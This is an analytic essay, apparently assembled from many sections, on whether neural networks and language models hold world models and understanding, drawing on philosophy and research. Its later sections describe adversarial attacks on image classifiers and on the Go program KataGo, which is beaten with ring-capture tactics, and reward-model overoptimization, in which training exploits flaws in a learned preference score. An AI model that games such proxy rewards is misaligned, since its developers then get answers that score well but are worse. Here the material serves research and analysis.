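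A Keplerian network might also fail a test for Newton's model and still have a model of orbits. The inductive bias probe compares a network with one world model chosen by the researcher, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. A low score shows that the network doesn't generalise as that model would. It may generalise according to some other model, or a patchwork of rules that work only in particular situations. Vafa and colleagues favour the second explanation, and cite a 2024 study of an Othello network that concluded the network had learned a "bag of heuristics".

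The simple learner with access to the true state predicted forces well from the same few examples, so the examples contained enough information. If the network had represented positions and distances in a form that further training could easily use, it should have done much better. Its failure to transfer is therefore strong evidence against a readily usable Newtonian model in that network, but only weak evidence against any model of orbits.

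A successful decoder does not show that a network has the right model, because a world model has to represent how states change as well as the states themselves. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrated this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave a planner a perfect description of the current state but added errors to its predictions of the next one. Decoders could still recover the state perfectly, but the planner performed worse.

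Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested three existing programs that learn world models, on simple tasks of this sort. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even when their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When TD-MPC2 had to plan using only its learned predictions of what would happen next, without the other parts it had trained for the task, its rewards fell sharply on two of the three tasks it had learned from images, apparently because those other parts had been making up for a poor model.

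### Tests on large language models

The orbit and Othello networks each learned from scratch on one narrow kind of data. Large language models have trained on many descriptions of Newton's law, so they might do better. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star, with the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked it to fill in the other 440 values. They did not tell the models what the numbers measured.

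Newton's law makes this task easy. In the example Vafa and colleagues print, the star is at (0, 0), and the number beside the position (−26.06, −7.01) is 0.0000291. Multiplying that by the squared distance, about 728, gives 0.0212. This product is the same at every position, so the number for the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), must be 0.0212 divided by about 657, or 0.0000323. Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from any of them. The models could surely have stated the law if asked, but they did not apply it to an unlabelled column of figures.

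More recent studies ask models to find a law and write it down. In Wiemann, Smith and colleagues' *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), models run experiments in 22 simulated worlds with altered physics, such as ones where gravity weakens unusually fast with distance or some particles are invisible. They then submit a program that predicts how things move and an explanation in words. With five attempts at each world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed on both the program and the explanation in half of the worlds, and GPT-5.5 did so in 36 per cent.

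GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score for its explanations, though the difference in explanation scores (0.61 against 0.59) was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5's use of additional experiments is a better sign that prediction and explanation can diverge. After four rounds, its predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

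*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 problems from current research. In one part, the models looked for formulas that fit real data, and another language model checked whether each formula respected known scientific constraints. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was more scientifically valid only 53.6 per cent of the time. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no connection, and counting ties in validity as half pulls the result towards 50. For pairs with a large difference in fit, the figure rose to 66.4 per cent. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a peak that does not exist.

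In the other part, Huang and colleagues changed the structure of published laws and asked the models to discover the new versions by experiment. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42 per cent of the problems. The models were much better at recovering the published part, which they could sometimes remember. For a variant of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models found the familiar form and none found the complete law.

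When there is more than one correct model, a capable system may reasonably produce one that differs from the reference. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five language models wrote programs that simulate simple games. Of the 134 programs that ran properly, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference, and the rest mostly contained additional structure. On some games, all five models departed from the reference. The study suggests that those games probably allow several reasonable descriptions, in which case a mismatch with the reference is not an error.

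The orbit network's specific failure is weak evidence about large language models. Other small transformers did not fail in the same way once Liu and colleagues changed the form of the input and the length of the context. GPT-6's 42 per cent result also shows that a current model can often find an unfamiliar law when it can run experiments and write programs. But accurate predictions were a poor guide to scientific validity for large models too.

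But these newer studies assess the formulas that a model outputs, and a model can output a correct formula without using it in its other predictions. The inductive bias probe is designed to detect such gaps. Vafa and colleagues could not run it in full on the commercial models, because it involves fine-tuning a hundred copies and the companies do not release the networks.

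## Does a useful model of a concept amount to understanding it?

A language model that can state Newton's law but doesn't apply it to a column of figures seems to lack some understanding of gravity. But the ideal gas law is false, and most people would say it still helps physicists understand gases. Philosophers disagree about why some useful models with errors count as understanding and others don't.

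### Does understanding require truth?

Knowledge is factive, meaning it requires truth. Nobody can know that the Sun goes round the Earth, however good their reasons for believing it, because it doesn't. Factivists about understanding hold that understanding also requires truth, so a false model gives no understanding of its target. Someone who thinks a dragon eats the Sun during an eclipse doesn't understand eclipses, even if they can predict the dates.

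Non-factivists point to the idealisations in science. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, mentions frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents as falsehoods that seem to help scientists understand real things. The best-known defence of non-factivism is *True Enough* (2017) by the American philosopher Catherine Elgin. No ideal gas exists, but Elgin holds that the idea of one displays a relation between pressure, volume and temperature that real gases roughly share, much as a paint card displays the colour of the paint in the tin. She also argues from the history of science that Copernicus understood the planets' motions better than Ptolemy did, though he was wrong to build them out of circles, and that Kepler understood them better still. If understanding required truth throughout, it would be hard to call this progress in understanding.

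Factivists have several replies. Jonathan Kvanvig requires truth only of the central claims in a body of beliefs, so Copernicus can get credit for putting the Sun in the middle. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* describes two others. Michael Strevens thinks a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference. On this reading, setting the size of molecules to zero conveys the truth that their size hardly matters in a thin gas. Insa Lawler thinks idealisations help scientists extract true information, and that only this information is part of their understanding.

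Collin Rice objects that the true and false parts of a model often can't be separated, because the idealisations run throughout it. If so, a factivist can't set the false parts aside and credit the scientist with understanding the rest. Factivists and their opponents both accept that physicists understand gases, and neither side thinks this is because molecules actually have no size. They disagree about whether this false assumption is part of the understanding or only a means to it.

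Suppose a neural network accurately predicts the pressure of thin gases, using an internal model in which molecules have no size. A factivist can say that the network understands thin gases if it also represents the true relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and if the false assumption about size makes no difference. Elgin can count the whole model as understanding without separating its true parts from its false ones.

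Elgin's view doesn't excuse every useful error, though. Some of the Othello networks produced boards with wrong discs that happened to allow the right moves. A factivist would say that such a network may understand which moves are legal but doesn't understand the position. Elgin could agree, because a misplaced disc doesn't display any feature of the real board, even if it does no harm this turn. The same applies to the forager who thinks a mushroom's smell is its poison. Physicists also know roughly when to stop trusting the gas law, and if the network gave equally confident answers about very dense gases, either side could count that against it.

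Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements and gets 83 per cent of the test questions right. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and gets only 76 per cent right because it ignores air resistance. Which program understands falling objects better?

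Chen and colleagues call an account of understanding ability-based if it equates understanding with good performance. LOOK-UP seems to understand better on such an account. On a model-based account, understanding consists in having the right internal representations, and EQUATION understands better because it represents how distance depends on time. But an ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the test includes times that aren't in the table. For 2.5 seconds, the formula gives about 31 metres, while the table has no entry. So EQUATION may well have the better understanding, even though its model is false and its score is lower. A factivist can accept this too, by giving EQUATION credit only for the true part of its model, that without air the distance grows with the square of the time.

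### Freeborn's account

The philosopher David Freeborn proposed a standard for machines in April 2026 that doesn't require a model to be true throughout. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a system understands a property of a target when four conditions hold:

- The system contains an internal model that is adequate, in Parker's sense, for predicting the property.
- The model tracks real regularities and is not just a memorised list.
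- Stable rules connect the model to the target. In a neural network, these include the steps that turn a situation into input and the output into a claim about the situation.
- The system itself can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions.

Freeborn takes the idea of a real regularity from Daniel Dennett. A regularity is real if someone could describe it more briefly than by listing the data, and if the description supports reliable predictions. If L(D) is the length of the plain list, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified, then the hypothesis compresses the data when

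L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

One of Freeborn's examples is a network that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. A list of the answers for all 12,769 possible pairs would take about 87,000 bits, whereas the rule fits in a sentence. Freeborn trained the network on 60 per cent of the pairs. It soon got nearly all of these right but did badly on the rest for a long time. After many more rounds of training on the same pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose sharply to nearly perfect, a delayed improvement that researchers call "grokking". Freeborn also found that the trained network's answers depended mainly on the sum of the two numbers, as they should. On this account, the network went from memorising to understanding while its score on the training pairs hardly changed.

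In another example, a network learned a number for each of 262,144 points in space. The number was zero on the surface of a torus, or ring. The learned surface was made of small flat pieces instead of being smooth, but like a real torus, it was connected and had exactly one hole. Nobody had told the network anything about holes. Freeborn concludes that it understood this property of the torus.

This conclusion is doubtful under Freeborn's own fourth condition. A separate program built the surface from the network's numbers and counted its holes. Freeborn describes this program in one place as part of the system and in another as the investigator's tool. If it is only a tool, the network contains the information about the hole but can't derive anything from it.

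Freeborn also fitted two networks to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned a curve of the planet's position in the sky over time. The other could only choose among elliptical orbits, and it found an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn credits the first network with a little understanding and the second with more, but admits that much of the second's success is due to whoever limited it to ellipses.

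Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems often understand things, but in a fractured way. They tend to rely on a patchwork of local rules rather than a few general principles, and their internal variables often don't match the natural ones. Many such patchworks fit any given data, and training finds them easily because it works by small improvements. Once the error is low, nothing pushes the network to reorganise. The addition network did reorganise, but its training included a penalty on large parameters, which favours simpler solutions. Freeborn also cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb.

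The examples give stronger support to the claim that networks can understand than to the claim that their understanding is usually fractured. The addition network learned a single general rule, and the evidence for patchworks comes mostly from other people's research. People's understanding is often fractured too. As Freeborn points out, someone who can catch a ball has learned something real about how balls move, but would probably miss one on the Moon.

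Freeborn also calls the account deliberately thin and doesn't offer it as an analysis of the ordinary word "understanding". A sceptic could therefore accept everything Freeborn reports about these networks and still argue that real understanding requires more.

### Networks as toy models

Sullivan compares false but useful networks with the toy models that scientists use. In one such model, from 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of counter on a board and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produced a segregated board. No real city works like this, since moving costs money and institutions discriminate, but many social scientists think they have learned something from the model.

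The philosopher James Nguyen explains that a model doesn't have to resemble its target, as long as there is a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about the target. Segregation is inevitable in Schelling's model, and the key translates this into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have preferences like those in the model is susceptible to segregation. Similarly, we can learn as much about a face from a photograph with inverted colours as from an ordinary one if we know how to invert the colours back.

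Sullivan applies this to a network that detects skin cancer. Its designers shrank and distorted the photographs it learned from, so the altered images resemble skin less than the originals did. With the right key, doctors could still learn from the network. If they found out which features it relies on, they could infer that those features may be signs of melanoma.

The comparison is less helpful when nobody knows the key. Schelling knew which falsehoods were in his model because he put them there, whereas a network's falsehoods mostly arise in training. Sullivan accepts that the key may be unknown, and that a network alone usually shows only how something might work until other evidence connects it to the target. Sullivan also proposes that networks fail to provide understanding when their idealisations fail, but leaves for later work the question of when that happens.

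The toy-model argument is also about whether scientists can gain understanding from a network. Even if they can, the network itself may not understand anything. For example, sociologists learn about cities from Schelling's board, but the board doesn't understand cities.

The philosopher Eamon Duede also regards these networks as highly idealised models, but is more cautious about what their internal parts represent. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a network's internal activity represents something if it plays a suitable part in producing the network's behaviour. In the relational sense, a model represents something by corresponding to it. A network that predicts athletes' scores from their height and weight has inputs and outputs that correspond to real quantities, so the model as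 a whole represents its target in this sense. Duede argues that we have no good general reason to think that its internal parts do too.

Duede compares a network to a lattice gas, a simple model that physicists have used to simulate flowing liquids. Particles hop between points on a grid, and the simulated large-scale flow is about right. But anyone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about what water is made of. Duede thinks researchers make a similar mistake when they read scientific knowledge into a network's layers. In one case, a network that predicted properties of materials seemed to group chemical elements as the periodic table does, and the researchers concluded that it had learned essential chemistry. Duede objects that such patterns can be interpreted in too many ways.

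This is a good reason not to assume that a network's parts correspond to parts of the world, but researchers can sometimes test whether they do. When researchers altered the Othello network's internal activity, its predicted moves changed to match, which is much better evidence than a suggestive pattern in the layers. Duede also argues that if every unit helps to represent everything, no single unit is likely to have a fixed meaning. Even if so, a combination of units can still have one, as in the Othello network.

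### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Language models raise a further difficulty because many of them learned mostly from text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They defined form as the marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Training data that contain only form lack the other side of that relation.

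Bender and Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting their replies, although it has never seen anything they talk about. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself. It manages small talk, but then that person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have nothing useful to say, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

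Bender and Koller's octopus argument has not held up as a prediction about language models. They tried the message about the bear on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies, but current models give sensible advice. The argument about meaning still stands, since an octopus might give good advice about bears without knowing what a bear is. But it is hard to say what the octopus would do differently if it did know, at least while it can only send messages.

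The Othello network is a more direct reply, because it learned only from lists of moves, which are pure form, and came to represent a board it had never seen. Bender and Koller could answer that a list of moves completely determines the position, while text about the world leaves much of the world undetermined. They could add that nothing connects the network's "board" to a physical one. Both points are fair, but the example shows that a system can recover some of the structure behind a text from the text alone.

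Others reply that language models are connected to the world through people. Chen and colleagues describe the view that the word "strawberry" in a model's output refers to strawberries because the people who wrote its training texts had seen and eaten them. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but we can still refer to him because our use of the name traces back to him through other people. Critics answer that this connection isn't enough without senses and a body, or without the intention to communicate.

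Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone, and accepted that other kinds of data might make a difference. Their argument applies less clearly to the many current systems that also learn from images, the results of running programs, and people's reactions.

### Are tests made for people valid for machines?

A few questions are enough to test whether a person understands haiku, because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake every time, so one question can expose it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that the same exam may not work for a language model, because the model may misunderstand haiku in ways no person would.

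They put the argument formally. Let X be the set of all texts that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

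Keystone questions are chosen so that a person can get them all right only by interpreting the concept correctly. A machine may interpret the concept in a way no person would, so it could get every keystone question right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

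They conclude that such tests are valid for machines only if machines misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. Strictly, this is too strong, because a test would also work on a machine whose misunderstandings were unlike people's if each one led to a wrong answer on at least one question. But we don't usually know what those misunderstandings might be, so we can't assume that a test designed for people will catch them.

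To find out how common the problem is, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts by judging whether something was an example, producing examples, and editing examples so that they would or wouldn't fit.

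When a model had defined a concept correctly, its average failure score was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for judging examples so that pure guessing would score 1. A score of 0.55 therefore means that the models misjudged about 28 per cent of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

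Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers were consistent with each other. They asked models to produce an example of a concept and then to classify it as an example or not. The average inconsistency was 0.22, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing. In a more general test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. The average failure score was 0.62, which Mancoridis and colleagues consider a lower bound because a model may miss some of its own mistakes.

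The two tests of consistency give very different results for the same models. Claude 3.5 was the second worst of nine on the test with examples and the best on the test with questions. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, we would expect them to agree more closely.

The general test may also count ordinary slips as misunderstanding. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, a model considers a case where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answers that the two people are third cousins, but then fails to accept its own answer. Many people who know what a cousin is would hesitate over that question too.

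A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison with people. Students often memorise a definition that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for humans. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass. This only slightly improved a passing model's chance of getting ten further examples right. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, which a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would meet only 35 per cent of the time.

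One objection is that the tasks are too hard. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of the examples are convincing, but scores from people who took the same tests would be much better evidence.

Some of the failures may have other causes. Language models process text in chunks of letters and don't hear it, so a model might know what a rhyme is and still be bad at finding one. In the psychology tasks, experts decided the correct answers by judging Reddit posts, so a model that disagreed with them may have had a slightly different concept of "sunk cost fallacy". Neither explanation covers the mistakes about game theory.

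The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures are a poor guide to current models. But the argument about tests doesn't depend on those figures, and it applies to any machine that might misunderstand things in unfamiliar ways.

### Three claims about a concept

People who say that an AI system understands a concept may mean that it uses the concept well, that it has the same concept that people have, or that its model of the concept is true. Each can hold without the others, and each needs different evidence.

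Good performance on varied and unfamiliar tasks is evidence that a system uses a concept well. We can't tell from it whether the system has the same concept people have, and a system could also do well using false idealisations.

Whether a system has the same concept as people depends on how it treats unusual cases, including the mistakes it makes. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a network that recognised a picture of a panda but called it a gibbon after someone added a faint pattern that people can't see. The network evidently relied on something that people don't. Such clues can still be useful, because textures too fine for people to notice can be reliable signs of what an object is. A network that identified sweaters by such a texture might be right nearly all the time and still not have our concept of a sweater.

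Freiesleben also finds evidence that networks share some human concepts. Engineers can often reuse most of a trained network for a new task, which would be unlikely to work if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to its original data. Researchers can also find a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a human category, and check whether moving along it changes the network's answers. In this way, they found that one network used the colour red to recognise fire engines.

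The evidence that single units stand for human concepts is much weaker. Freiesleben suggests that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept applies and removing it damages the network's ability to use the concept. In one study of image networks, researchers linked a unit to a concept if the areas it responded to overlapped the labelled areas by as little as 4 per cent, and even the best examples reached only about 30 per cent. When researchers later removed units linked to a class of images, performance on that class fell by only about 8 per cent on average. So if these networks have our concepts, they probably spread each one over many units.

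A model can share people's concept of something and still be false, because people can be wrong. In the eighteenth century, most chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. A language model trained only on their books might learn to use the word as they did, defining it correctly, applying it to new cases and making the same mistakes. It would then have their concept of phlogiston and a false model of fire. The chemists would agree with its answers, so we could find the error only by comparing those answers with how fire behaves.

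## When does a useful but incorrect concept fail?

Phlogiston, the substance that burning materials were thought to release, was a useful enough concept until chemists began weighing things carefully. Metals gain weight when they burn, but they should lose weight if they are releasing a substance. The concept had been wrong from the start, but for decades its errors seldom caused problems.

Two things can expose the errors in a model that has worked well. The cases it is applied to can change, which is called distribution shift, or a person or an automatic process can search for cases it gets wrong. Even without hostile intent, a program that tries thousands of answers and keeps whichever one a model rates highest will tend to find answers that the model overrates.

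### Changed cases and chosen cases

A model's error is an average over the cases it meets, so rare mistakes hardly affect it. Suppose a model is wrong about one case in 1,000 and right about the rest. If circumstances change, but no kind of case becomes more than c times as common as before, then

new error ≤ c × old error.

With c = 5, the error can't rise above 0.5 per cent. A mild shift therefore adds little error to an accurate model. The error becomes large only if some cases become far more common, as edible pale mushrooms did when the forager moved.

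A search can produce a very large c. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which can make an answer up to n times as likely as in a single draw. Suppose a scoring model badly overrates one answer in 1,000. Among 1,000 random answers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is overrated, and the program will keep an overrated answer if it has the highest score.

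### Image features that people can't see

Networks that label photographs can make mistakes after tiny changes to an image. For example, a faint pattern made one network call a panda a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these mistakes, which many researchers had regarded as glitches, came from networks using real information that people can't see.

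They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, then

usefulness of f = the average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness of f = the average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ),

where δ can be any change from a chosen set of small changes. A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive but small changes can reduce it to zero or below.

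A feature can be reliable but invisible to people. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel is on average 0.03 units brighter than normal in pictures of dogs and 0.03 units darker in pictures of cats. Individual pixels vary at random by about 1 unit, so nobody could see the difference. But averaging all 10,000 pixels reduces the random variation to about 0.01, so a network that uses the average will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Darkening every pixel of a dog picture by 0.06 will make the network almost certain to call it a cat. The feature's usefulness is about 0.95, and its robust usefulness under changes of this size is about −0.95.

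To find out whether real photographs contain features like this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose a new label for it, say "cat".
2. Change the photograph very slightly, until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Put the changed photograph in a new training set with the label "cat".
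4. Train a new network on many such images, and test it on normal photographs with their true labels.

In one version they chose the new labels at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog as a cat. The table gives the accuracy on normal photographs for two standard image collections.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
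| Changed photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from visible shapes would call dogs cats, and so would do worse than guessing on normal photographs. The networks did much better than guessing, so the faint patterns must carry information about how real cats look in photographs.

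Ilyas and colleagues also made training images that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist small changes to its input. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way also resisted such changes fairly well. So the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

Later work has qualified this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some changes fool a network without using any predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these changes "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are much less useful to networks that learn without labels, which suggests that these features suit training with labels more than image recognition in general.

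The hidden features may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small patterns that look like noise on their own but occur together with shapes people recognise. Others respond to artefacts of the dataset. If most of the dog pictures came from one brand of camera, for instance, a trace of that camera would stop predicting "dog" once people started using another brand.

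The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use a network's features in our own categories if we could see them. We might use a texture that all cats share, but nobody would use a trace left by the camera to decide what a cat is. We can't tell which kind of feature a network relies on from its accuracy on photographs from the same source as its training data.

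### Stones in a ring

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. These empty points are called the group's liberties, so a group with few liberties may be in danger of capture.

KataGo, a freely available Go program, is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat it. This attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The table shows how often the attacker won when KataGo searched to different depths before each move.

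| Search steps per move by KataGo | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker loses to amateurs, and a public Go server ranked it as a beginner. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

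A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Much deeper search didn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion search steps in each of five decisive positions, it chose a losing move every time.

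KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In each layer of KataGo's network, a point on the board receives information only from nearby points. The network could count a group's liberties by keeping a running total from stone to stone, adding any new liberties at each one. This gives the right total for a line or a branching shape. In a large ring, the running total can return to where it started and include the same liberties again. If a ring has four liberties and the count goes round three times, the network will arrive at 12 and treat the group as safe.

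Wu contrasts two concepts of liberties in Go. One is the number of different empty points that touch a group. The other is a running total that doesn't record which points it has already counted. The running total takes less memory to compute, and the two agree unless there is a large ring. Wu estimates that vulnerable large rings occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so the running total rarely fails.

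Some evidence supports this explanation. Wu found that editing the position to break the ring consistently removes the misjudgement, even if the inner group is still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. A few parts of the network responded very differently to the two positions, and later training on rings changed those same parts.

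This evidence shows that rings matter, but it doesn't show that the network counts in the way Wu describes. Wu was only a little over 70 per cent confident that the explanation was broadly right. An ordinary program also gives KataGo exact liberty counts, but only for groups with three liberties or fewer, which may be why KataGo detects the danger so late.

In the same discussion, one reader took the case as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because liberties are an exceptionally clear concept and KataGo still learned something slightly different. Another reader replied that such attacks are part of how a learner would reach the right concept. Attempts to repair KataGo give some evidence about whether this is true.

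In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won only about 6 per cent of games against KataGo without search and lost all 400 test games against KataGo with search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 search steps, still by capturing rings.

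In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each one. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board.

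| Defended program | Search steps per move | Won by a new ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, the attacker that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version won 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. The attacker that won 81 per cent in the third row won 4 per cent at 4,096 steps. However, the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42 per cent at 65,536 steps.

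The vision transformer's failure weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on passing information between neighbours, but the rarity of rings remains a likely cause. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu, who developed KataGo, noted that fights around rings come in an enormous number of varieties. These fights seldom arise when KataGo plays against itself, and what it learns from other fights doesn't carry over well enough.

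Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones when a rule against repeating an earlier position prevents it from recapturing. An attacker exploiting this weakness won 91 per cent of games at 512 search steps. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions don't depend on which version of the rule applies, probably because the rule almost never matters.

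### Training on a model of what people prefer

Developers of language models often use a reward model, a learned model of human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model can fit the comparisons well and still be unreliable as a training target.

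*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 per cent and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. That feature is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but gives the highest score to the rare third answer, which is the worst.

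Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger pressure to score well. Without training, the average quality is 0.74. With λ = 0.1 it rises to 0.82, because probability shifts from the second answer to the first. With λ = 0.01 it falls to 0.40, because the model gives the third answer almost every time.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected answers or trained language models to score well on the smaller models, and checked the resulting answers with the gold model.

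They measured the pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, measured from its starting level, approximately followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β. The table applies it to an invented reward model with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

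| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

Random noise in the scores wouldn't normally cause the decline in quality. If quality and noise follow independent bell curves with equal variance, half of every extra point of score is real quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

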